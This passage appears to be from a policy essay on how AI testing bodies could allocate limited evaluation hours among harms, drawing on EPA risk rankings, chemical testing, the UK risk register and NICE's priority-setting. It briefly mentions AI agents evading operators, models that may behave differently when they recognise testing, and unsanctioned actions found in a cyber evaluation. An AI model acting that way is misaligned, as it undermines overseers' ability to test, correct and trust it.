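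The legal scholar Donald Hornstein objected that risk rankings encourage officials to treat a set of painful trade-offs as fixed and make the best of them. In *Lessons from federal pesticide regulation on the paradigms and politics* (1993), he proposes a "cause-oriented approach" instead. EPA could use a ranking of pesticides by the cancers they cause to decide which to restrict, but asking why farmers use so much pesticide might lead to changes in farm policy that reduced all the risks at once. Nobody would then have to decide whether cancer in farm workers was worse than dead fish.

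This objection is serious, and it applies to AI too. Officials who argue over whether to test a model for bias or for hacking have already accepted that they will get only a short time with it before release. A rule that gave outside testers twice as long could help with both harms. But a testing body usually can't make that rule, and somebody has to decide what to do until it exists. Hornstein's argument is therefore more useful as advice to a legislature than as a way to plan next month's testing.

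Defenders of comparative risk replied that ranking risks did not rule out prevention, since the Science Advisory Board had already told EPA to prefer preventing pollution to cleaning it up. Minard argued that the critics were attacking EPA's early work, which experts had done in private, and that the states had since brought in the public and added criteria such as fairness. That answers Bullard's objection better than Hornstein's, since a more democratic ranking still takes the available choices as given. Paterson and Andrews note that most critics focused on one weakness, the difficulty of making a risk assessment capture everything the public values.

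Hammitt (1997), in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, accepted part of the case for starting from solutions. To reduce as much risk as possible, an agency should rank its possible actions by how much risk each removes per dollar. Suppose pollutant A causes 1,000 illnesses a year, B causes 600 and C causes 200, and another $1 million would prevent 5 illnesses from A, 2 from B and 20 from C. The agency should spend the money on C, even though it causes the fewest illnesses, and should rank B last.

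Ranking actions also avoids the difficulty that a problem's rank depends on how broadly it is defined. Air pollution may come near the top of a list as a single item. If the agency divides it into soot, ozone and carbon monoxide, some of these will rank high and others low. There is no rule for how finely to divide them, so someone could raise or lower a problem's position by changing its definition.

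But an agency needs to know much more to rank actions than to rank risks. It has to estimate what each measure would cost, how well it would work, and whether it would create new risks. Hammitt thinks a ranking of risks can be an acceptable shortcut when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce. There is little reason to expect this in AI testing. The tests for what may be the gravest harm are the least developed, and in the invented cases from the discussion of information value, the more useful test was for the smaller harm.

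### Experiments with an imaginary school

Most of these projects gave participants long technical reports with different kinds of data for each problem, and no one checked whether another group would have produced the same ranking. Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to fix both shortcomings with a method they published in 2001 and tested on 22 health and safety risks to pupils at a fictitious middle school.

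Specialists first wrote a short summary sheet for each risk. All the sheets had the same layout and described the same attributes, such as the expected number of deaths and how well scientists understood the risk, so participants could compare any two risks side by side. Each participant ranked the risks by overall judgement and also said how much each attribute mattered. The researchers used those answers to calculate a second ranking for each person. Groups then discussed the risks and agreed on a ranking, after which participants could revise their own.

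The researchers tried this with 218 risk managers. People's overall judgements matched the rankings calculated from the weights they gave each attribute reasonably well. Different groups produced similar rankings, discussion tended to bring individuals' rankings closer together, and most participants were satisfied with the result. People often agreed on the ranking even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most.

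That last finding is encouraging for a testing body whose staff have different values, but the experiment was in some ways an easy case. Most of the risks were injuries and illnesses among the same few hundred children, and some were worse than others in almost every respect. Agreement was lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance, which the four AI harms probably resemble more than the others. The summary sheets were also accurate by definition, because the school was fictional. Writing such a sheet for loss of control would require first settling much of what people disagree about.

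EPA later funded work to extend this kind of experiment to ecological risks, using a hypothetical county in the Midwest. Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis adapted the Carnegie Mellon method to homeland security, with sheets for ten hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic flu, terrorist bombs and cyberattacks. They had to describe storms, which have long records, in the same format as attacks that had never taken place.

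### Terrorism, floods and the British register

The US Department of Homeland Security, which deals with both terrorism and natural disasters, had hoped to assess all its risks together. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, recommended against trying.

The committee thought the department had good methods for natural hazards but not for terrorism. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but terrorists, unlike rivers, respond to defenses by choosing another target. The committee concluded that combining such different risks into one number would probably mislead people, and that the department should instead compare them qualitatively, showing the different kinds of consequence separately.

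Cyber misuse resembles terrorism in that criminals adapt to defences. Biased career advice is more like the flood, since a model doesn't change its answers because they are being measured, though this may not hold for models that can recognise they are being tested. The committee's warning therefore applies to the four AI harms even if a testing body could agree on how bad each one was. The probabilities come from methods of such different quality that combining them would give a false impression of precision.

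The UK's National Risk Register combines different kinds of harm into one impact score. It describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency, from a pandemic to an attack on the electricity grid, and plots it by likelihood and impact. To calculate the impact, assessors first score several kinds of harm separately on a scale that runs up to 5, including deaths, economic cost, disruption to essential services and environmental damage. More than 1,000 deaths gets the top score, as do losses of tens of billions of pounds. Each step up the scale represents several times as much damage as the one before. This allows small accidents and national disasters to fit on one chart, but it also makes the combined score hard to interpret.

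The register helps emergency planners prepare for many events at once, and a hospital that is ready for a pandemic is also better prepared for a chemical leak. Rough scores are good enough for that, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to move 500 hours of testing from one harm to another.

The register's use of different time horizons is worth borrowing. Assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of malicious attacks over only two, because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. The register has not placed AI as a whole on its grid. The 2023 edition listed it among "chronic" risks, long-term problems that make emergencies more likely or harder to deal with.

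### How toxicologists ration tests

EPA's rankings were about where to reduce pollution. Chemical testing is a closer parallel to AI evaluation because, in both, testing itself is the limited resource.

In 1984 another National Research Council committee examined a sample drawn from more than 60,000 substances to see how much was known about them. It estimated that there was enough information to fully assess the health hazards of only 18% of drug ingredients, 10% of pesticide ingredients, 5% of food additives and 2% of cosmetic ingredients. It found no toxicity data for roughly four-fifths of other commercial chemicals. Regulators had concentrated on the products that the law required companies to test. A similar audit for AI would list the models on the market and record which harms each has been tested for, instead of counting the questions in benchmarks.

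The National Toxicology Program, a federal body that tests chemicals, has long let anyone nominate a substance, including companies, trade unions, other agencies and members of the public. Its staff consider how many people come into contact with the substance and whether there is reason to suspect it is harmful. They have also favoured substances that no company was likely to test, on the principle that manufacturers should pay to test their own products. Open nominations can reveal harms that specialists have overlooked, but they favour people organised enough to submit them. The teenagers in the career-advice experiment, for example, would never have known they had anything to nominate.

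In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to make EPA formally sort existing chemicals into high and low priority by hazard and exposure, without considering cost. Putting a chemical in the high-priority group starts a full risk evaluation, which EPA must finish within three and a half years. Each time EPA finishes an evaluation, it must choose another chemical to evaluate. The law also lets EPA order companies to run tests, a power that most AI testing bodies lack.

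The system has worked slowly. EPA designated its first 20 high-priority chemicals in December 2019, as the law required, but had not finished evaluating any of them when the deadline passed in mid-2023. The first final evaluation, of a flame retardant called TCEP, came out in September 2024. That December EPA designated five more high-priority chemicals, including vinyl chloride. Even if EPA evaluated 20 chemicals every three and a half years, it would need more than 7,000 years to evaluate the more than 40,000 in active use in the United States.

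Most of those chemicals don't need a full evaluation, which is why the low-priority group matters. The law also required EPA to put at least 20 chemicals in that group and explain why. A testing body that published its own low-priority list would have to say whether it left out a harm because the harm was minor, because someone else was testing for it, or because nobody knew how to test for it. The UK government's explanation for removing bias from the AI Security Institute's focus would have been easier to check in that form.

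Toxicologists also avoid some tests by predicting a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. This works fairly well for damage to genes, which scientists understand in some detail, and poorly for effects with many causes, such as harm to reproduction. AI testers can likewise predict a model's behavior from the developer's previous model. If the last version gave teenagers from poorer families less ambitious advice, the next version may well do the same unless somebody has worked on the problem. Predictions about hacking are less reliable, because a new model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't.

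### Rankings that go out of date

The greatest difference between AI and the older cases is how fast the risks change. A chemical stays the same while an agency evaluates it, and radon was no more dangerous in 1987 than in 1986. But between 2023 and the spring of 2026, AI models went from perhaps helping novices with a few hacking tasks to completing one of the UK institute's simulated attacks. If a project as slow as Maine's had begun at the end of 2023, it would be publishing its ranking about now, and much of its evidence on cyber misuse would be three years old.

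Scores for model capabilities need frequent revision, perhaps with every major release. Judgements about how much irreversibility or unfairness matters change more slowly, so a testing body has no reason to reopen them each time. Updating one without the other is easier if the body has recorded them separately, as EPA's staff did when they refused to merge their four lists. Seattle, which ran the longest-running local project, kept its ranking useful by continually updating the action plan that went with it.

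Measures can also go out of date. Hammitt describes how scientists once judged the danger from ozone-destroying chemicals by the average loss of ozone around the world. Then they discovered the hole over Antarctica, which their models had not explained. Ozone loss varied so much by place and season that the average was a poor guide to how much radiation reached people. Analysts switched to measuring the chlorine and bromine that do the damage. Similarly, AI testers who raised their token budgets found unexpected skills that had not appeared under their standard limits.

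Testing bodies can change their priorities more easily than EPA could. No collection of old statutes tells the UK institute how much to spend on each harm, so its managers could act on a new ranking within months. But the lack of statutes also makes it easier for politicians to intervene. A minister narrowed the institute's remit with a letter, whereas Congress would have had to amend several laws to change EPA's priorities.

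Established programmes have an advantage in any organisation, though. Morgenstern noticed that they build up data and use it to argue for more money, while a programme for a new problem struggles to make its case because so little is known about the problem. The institute's cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations when it published its research agenda. A team with a new idea for testing loss of control, or for measuring how chatbots treat poorer users, would have much less to show when asking for money. A manager who asks every team for equally strong evidence will keep funding work on the harms that the organisation already understands.

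Rankings of actions may also be easier to agree on than rankings of harms. Hammitt points out that people can support the same action for different reasons, as legislators often do. Officials who care most about cyberattacks and officials who care most about loss of control could both rank a test for unauthorised break-ins by AI agents first, while still disagreeing about which harm is worse.

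## Who should decide what counts for how much

Officials who disagree about which harm is worse can sometimes agree on which test to run next. When they can't, somebody has to decide how much an unfair job rejection or a stolen medical record counts compared with a small chance of disaster. That is a value judgement, and being good at testing models doesn't give anyone special authority to make it.

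### Four candidates

Technical experts have a good claim to decide how much a harm counts when facts and values are hard to separate. Someone who doesn't know how an AI agent might evade its operators can't sensibly say how much to worry about that risk. But knowing about AI doesn't make a person an authority on fairness, and expert panels such as MIT's may not represent the people affected. Charlton's *NICE and Fair?* reports that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, admitted in its early years that it had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people the service treats.

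Ministers can claim the right to decide because voters chose them and can remove them, but voters rarely see enough to judge their decisions. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, argue that accountability can make officials behave worse in such cases, because even rational voters will sometimes reward a bad decision over a good one. AI testing is probably an example, since a minister can look decisive by moving testers onto the subject of last month's headlines but gets little credit for funding tests that prevent a disaster voters never see.

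Members of the public pay for the testing and live with the harms. Most also have no particular stake in which team gets the hours, so they can act somewhat like a jury, which is the main argument in *Patient and public involvement* for consulting them. But Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, point out that a popular view can be unjust, and that public opinion can't settle a question that divides the public. The risk of injustice is acute for discrimination, because a majority would be deciding how much the mistreatment of minorities matters. Discussion doesn't always reduce division, either. The 15 New Zealanders whom Walker, Egan and colleagues (2019) brought together for two and a half days in *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* ended up further apart.

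The people most affected by a harm know things about it that nobody else does. Oregon's telephone survey went wrong partly because healthy people misjudged life with a disability. But each affected group has reason to favour its own cause, and some people don't know they have been harmed, like the teenagers whom a chatbot steered away from diplomacy. For loss of control, the affected group could be everyone.

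*Who decides who goes first?* (2025) asks what would make a decision fair, and then who is best able to meet those requirements. For a testing body, that probably means dividing the work. Testers would estimate what could happen, affected people would describe what the harms are like, a panel of the public would discuss the weights, and a board or minister would decide and answer for the decision. NICE has a version of this arrangement. It is accountable to the health department but runs its own operations, and *The Dobson-Rawlins Pact* (McPherson and Sunkin, 2019) asks whether that independence has weakened its scientific and legal accountability.

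### When the public and the experts disagree

In *Perception of Risk*, Paul Slovic (1987) compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity or technology killed in a year.

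Laypeople's rankings of risks didn't closely follow yearly deaths, even though they could estimate those deaths moderately well when researchers asked. Their rankings depended more on what Slovic called *dread*, which covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed. Slovic also described *unknown risk*, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Loss of control over AI would presumably score high on both.

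Some of the gap between the groups comes from error. People overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones such as strokes, and showing them the figures ought to change their minds. But some of the gap reflects concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. People can reasonably think a risk is worse when those who bear it never agreed to it, or when the damage can't be reversed.

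A good part of the gap comes instead from a disagreement about facts. Slovic and colleagues had found earlier that lay people expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They still ranked it riskiest, apparently because many of them expected an enormous toll in a disastrous year. Past death counts can neither confirm nor refute that belief, because it is about a rare event. The argument over loss of control is similar, except that the experts also disagree with one another.

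The difference between experts and everyone else may also be exaggerated. Slovic's expert group had only 15 members. In 2001, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with laypeople and found little evidence that experts generally judge risks differently, or more accurately.

A testing body could therefore give people the facts first and then see which disagreements remain, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did with their summary sheets. It shouldn't add "dread" as a separate criterion. If its list already includes worst-case size and unequal burden, adding dread would count both twice.

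### Which AI harms worry people

Public surveys on AI mostly ask what people have encountered or what they fear. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents. About 61% had come across false information from AI at least a few times, and 58% had come across AI-related financial fraud. Questions about what people have encountered, like incident reports, favour harms that people notice over hidden bias or a loss of control that hasn't happened yet.

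Many critics believe that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a *Nature* editorial that made this complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then judged, depending on the experiment, whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

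The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hinted at a distraction effect. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment.

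Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. Few people would say on reflection that human extinction matters about as much as biased software, so these ratings would make poor weights. They may show the same insensitivity to scale as the answers to the surveys about saving wildfowl.

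The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and all three took place in 2024, well before AI agents began breaking into government websites. They also can't settle the complaint as it applies to a testing body, which has limited hours. An hour it spends on loss of control can't be spent on discrimination, however worried the public remains about both.

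Better evidence would come from asking people what a testing body should do. The closest example is a September 2024 meeting where representatives of 15 universities, charities and research groups advised the American AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records that they wanted its work to cover harms from current uses of AI as well as security risks, and that some specifically mentioned bias in language models. But they were invited specialists, so their views can't substitute for those of the public or of people harmed by biased models.

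### A fair process instead of an agreed scale

Health services have lived with this problem for decades. Several countries set up national commissions in the hope of agreeing on principles for rationing care, and the principles turned out too general to decide real cases. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed agreeing on a procedure instead, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

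1. **Publicity.** The decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that the people affected can accept as relevant, even if they would weigh them differently.
3. **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

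Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how much priority the worst-off should get, and about whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. No principle that everyone accepts is precise enough to settle these disputes. People who disagree may still agree on a fair way of deciding, and if so, those who lose have a reason to accept the result. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a criminal trial, where a person can think the jury reached the wrong verdict and still accept the verdict as legitimate because the trial was fair.

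This would mean that people could agree on a testing body's budget without agreeing on how many biased rejections are as bad as a hospital attack. The minister and the lawyer could each keep their own view of how the two harms compare and accept a budget that matched neither view.

Critics reply that a procedure alone can't settle priorities. Charlton and DiStefano note that a coin toss is fair because neither heads nor tails is morally better, whereas some ways of dividing a health budget are better than others. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, finds Daniels "remarkably unclear" about the kind of fairness the process should provide.

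Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, makes the more practical objection that almost any consideration is relevant to some degree, so the list of relevant reasons keeps growing. NICE's list has included severity, innovation, the end of life, disadvantaged groups and children. Without a rule for weighing these, committees rely on intuition, and nobody can tell whether an intuition reflects careful thought, habit or pressure from a drug company. A testing body that listed severity, irreversibility, unfairness and national security as relevant could justify nearly any budget.

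Daniels concedes something close to this. The cancer and cardiac committees whose decisions seemed to support the approach were considering new technologies. They hadn't had to compare very different benefits for different groups of patients within a fixed budget, which is what a testing body has to do with harms.

The critics are right that the process doesn't produce weights. Somebody still has to propose some, and swing weights are a better starting point than intuition because other people can see and dispute them. The process does give people a way to expose bad reasons and correct mistakes. Charlton and DiStefano suggest a further check that doesn't require agreement on values: seeing whether an organisation's rules and decisions fit together. A persistent conflict between them is a sign that something is wrong, though consistency doesn't prove that the organisation's priorities are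 just.

### NICE's Citizens Council

NICE adopted Daniels and Sabin's conditions and also asked the public about values. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council, whose members were broadly representative of the adult population. They met in the style of a citizens' jury to answer a question from NICE, and NICE then received a report. In 2008, for example, NICE asked whether it should take the severity of an illness into account, and most members thought it should. The Council also helped produce a 2005 document on social value judgements that guided NICE's committees.

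*Reframing citizen deliberation* (2022), drawing on a study of the Council's first years, found that the Council was useful to NICE but that its reports never reconciled the members' different values into a single account. The reports therefore don't provide a set of weights. One would expect such disagreement in a representative group, and hiding it would have made the reports worse.

*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (2021) found no sign that the Council had met since 2015, and suggested that NICE's commitment to public values had weakened. When NICE looked for contractors to run a replacement, NICE Listens, it said it wanted a format it could adapt more easily to each topic. That doesn't explain why roughly six years passed between the Council's last report and the first NICE Listens workshops in late 2021.

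NICE now recruits a new group for each topic. One group considered how NICE should choose subjects for its guidance when it can't cover everything, which is much like the choice a testing body faces. According to Thinks Insight & Strategy's *NICE Listens* (2024), 56 people spent about 13 hours on this question over four weeks. They put the most emphasis on need for care and on evidence, but didn't want NICE to neglect a serious need because the evidence was thin. Someone who held the same view about AI would keep testing for loss of control while the tests were still poor.

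Health inequality divided the group throughout. Some participants at first doubted that it existed but changed their minds after working through case studies of its effects. In the end they broadly agreed that NICE should support fairness, though many still thought the government should deal with causes such as bad housing. A quick poll would have recorded their first reaction. The result also depends on who picks the case studies, so a testing body should let people with opposing views choose them.

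### Priorities that bend and priorities that freeze

A government can influence a testing body's priorities openly, as the British government did with its letter on bias, or less visibly, by asking for informal reports before publication. Funders can shift those priorities without giving any instructions. Suppose a body spends 2,000 of its 10,000 hours on discrimination, and a donor pays for another 5,000 hours on loss of control. Discrimination still gets 2,000 hours, but its share drops from 20% to 13% without anyone deciding that it should. This need not be harmful if the new work only adds to the existing work, but it becomes a problem when the new programme needs the same managers, computing power or limited time with an unreleased model.

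Fixed, published weights make this kind of pressure easier to spot, because a body that departs from them has to explain itself. But they can stay in place after the reasons for them have lapsed. NICE kept its standard price range for more than twenty years. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK’s National Institute*, describes how NICE came to rely on fixed rules, such as a higher price limit for drugs that extend the lives of dying patients, which left its committees less room for judgement. NICE's 2020 statement of principles barely explained those rules. Between 2008 and 2020, the share of the text about procedure rose from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%. An organisation can evidently describe its fair process at length without letting people find out why it values one thing above another.

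Fixed weights are riskier in AI than in medicine, because one new model can change the range of harms the weights were meant to cover. Developers can also use published weights to work out which harms are likely to get little scrutiny. An evaluation body can reduce that risk by publishing its reasons and roughly how much effort each type of harm gets, without disclosing which tests it will run or when.

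### The exclusion of bias

The UK institute's exclusion of bias does fairly well on Daniels and Sabin's first condition. Kyle explained the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee and placed copies in the libraries of both Houses. One reason he gave was that other government programmes dealt with bias. Another was that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he gave no evidence for this in the letter. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were more worried about present harms, including bias, than about catastrophe. People can worry about bias and still expect a security institute to leave it to somebody else, so this finding doesn't refute Kyle's claim, but it does mean the claim needed support.

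Both reasons are relevant, but Kyle applied the first one unevenly. He treated the existence of other programmes as a reason for the institute to drop bias. The letter also describes the National Cyber Security Centre as the country's technical authority on cyber security, including for AI, yet Kyle treated this as a reason for the institute to work with the agency. There may be a good explanation, such as that the agency can't test advanced models itself, but Kyle didn't give one. Charlton and DiStefano's check is meant to find this sort of conflict.

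The decision fails the other two conditions. Kyle's letter sets no date for reviewing the exclusion and offers no way to challenge it. Members of Parliament can question a minister, but a select committee can't overturn the decision. Kyle promised to keep Parliament informed about the institute's work, but that work no longer included bias, and he gave nobody the job of checking whether the other programmes were covering it. This doesn't show that excluding bias was wrong, since a fair process might have reached the same result. But a fair process would also have given critics an argument to respond to and a date for doing so.

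### Safeguards

A testing body could publish a short entry for every harm it leaves out. The entry would give the reason, name the organisation that should cover the harm instead, and describe what evidence would change the decision. That organisation should have agreed in writing, and it needs the means to do the work. For bias, that would include access to models before release, which the institute could help to arrange. If no organisation will accept the job, the public at least learns that nobody is doing it.

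Appeals should go to someone other than the original decision-maker. NICE has had an appeal mechanism from the start, which the Institute for Government (2016) lists as a possible reason for NICE's survival. Courts can help with enforcement, although Syrett (2011) explains that they examine the fairness of procedures rather than outcomes. In 2008, for instance, the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated the drug company Eisai unfairly by refusing to give it a fully working copy of the economic model behind a decision. Unlike companies, poorer teenagers can't afford such cases, so a testing body should also accept complaints from charities and researchers on other people's behalf.

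An evaluation body with 10,000 hours to allocate might reserve 1,000 for unexpected findings, such as the unsanctioned actions that turned up in a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026. It should decide beforehand who can release those hours and what happens to any left unused, or the largest team will probably take them. A much bigger reserve would let managers set priorities without explaining them.

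Every exclusion and every set of weights should also have an expiry date, so that keeping them requires fresh reasons. A panel of the public could revisit the weights every two or three years. The NICE dialogue took four weeks, while Maine's ranking of environmental risks took three years. But a panel on AI would need to answer harder questions than NICE's participants, who agreed on broad principles and largely left the balancing to NICE. To get usable weights, a testing body would have to ask people about specific trade-offs, such as whether they would give up early warning of one hospital attack to uncover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects 10,000 applicants.
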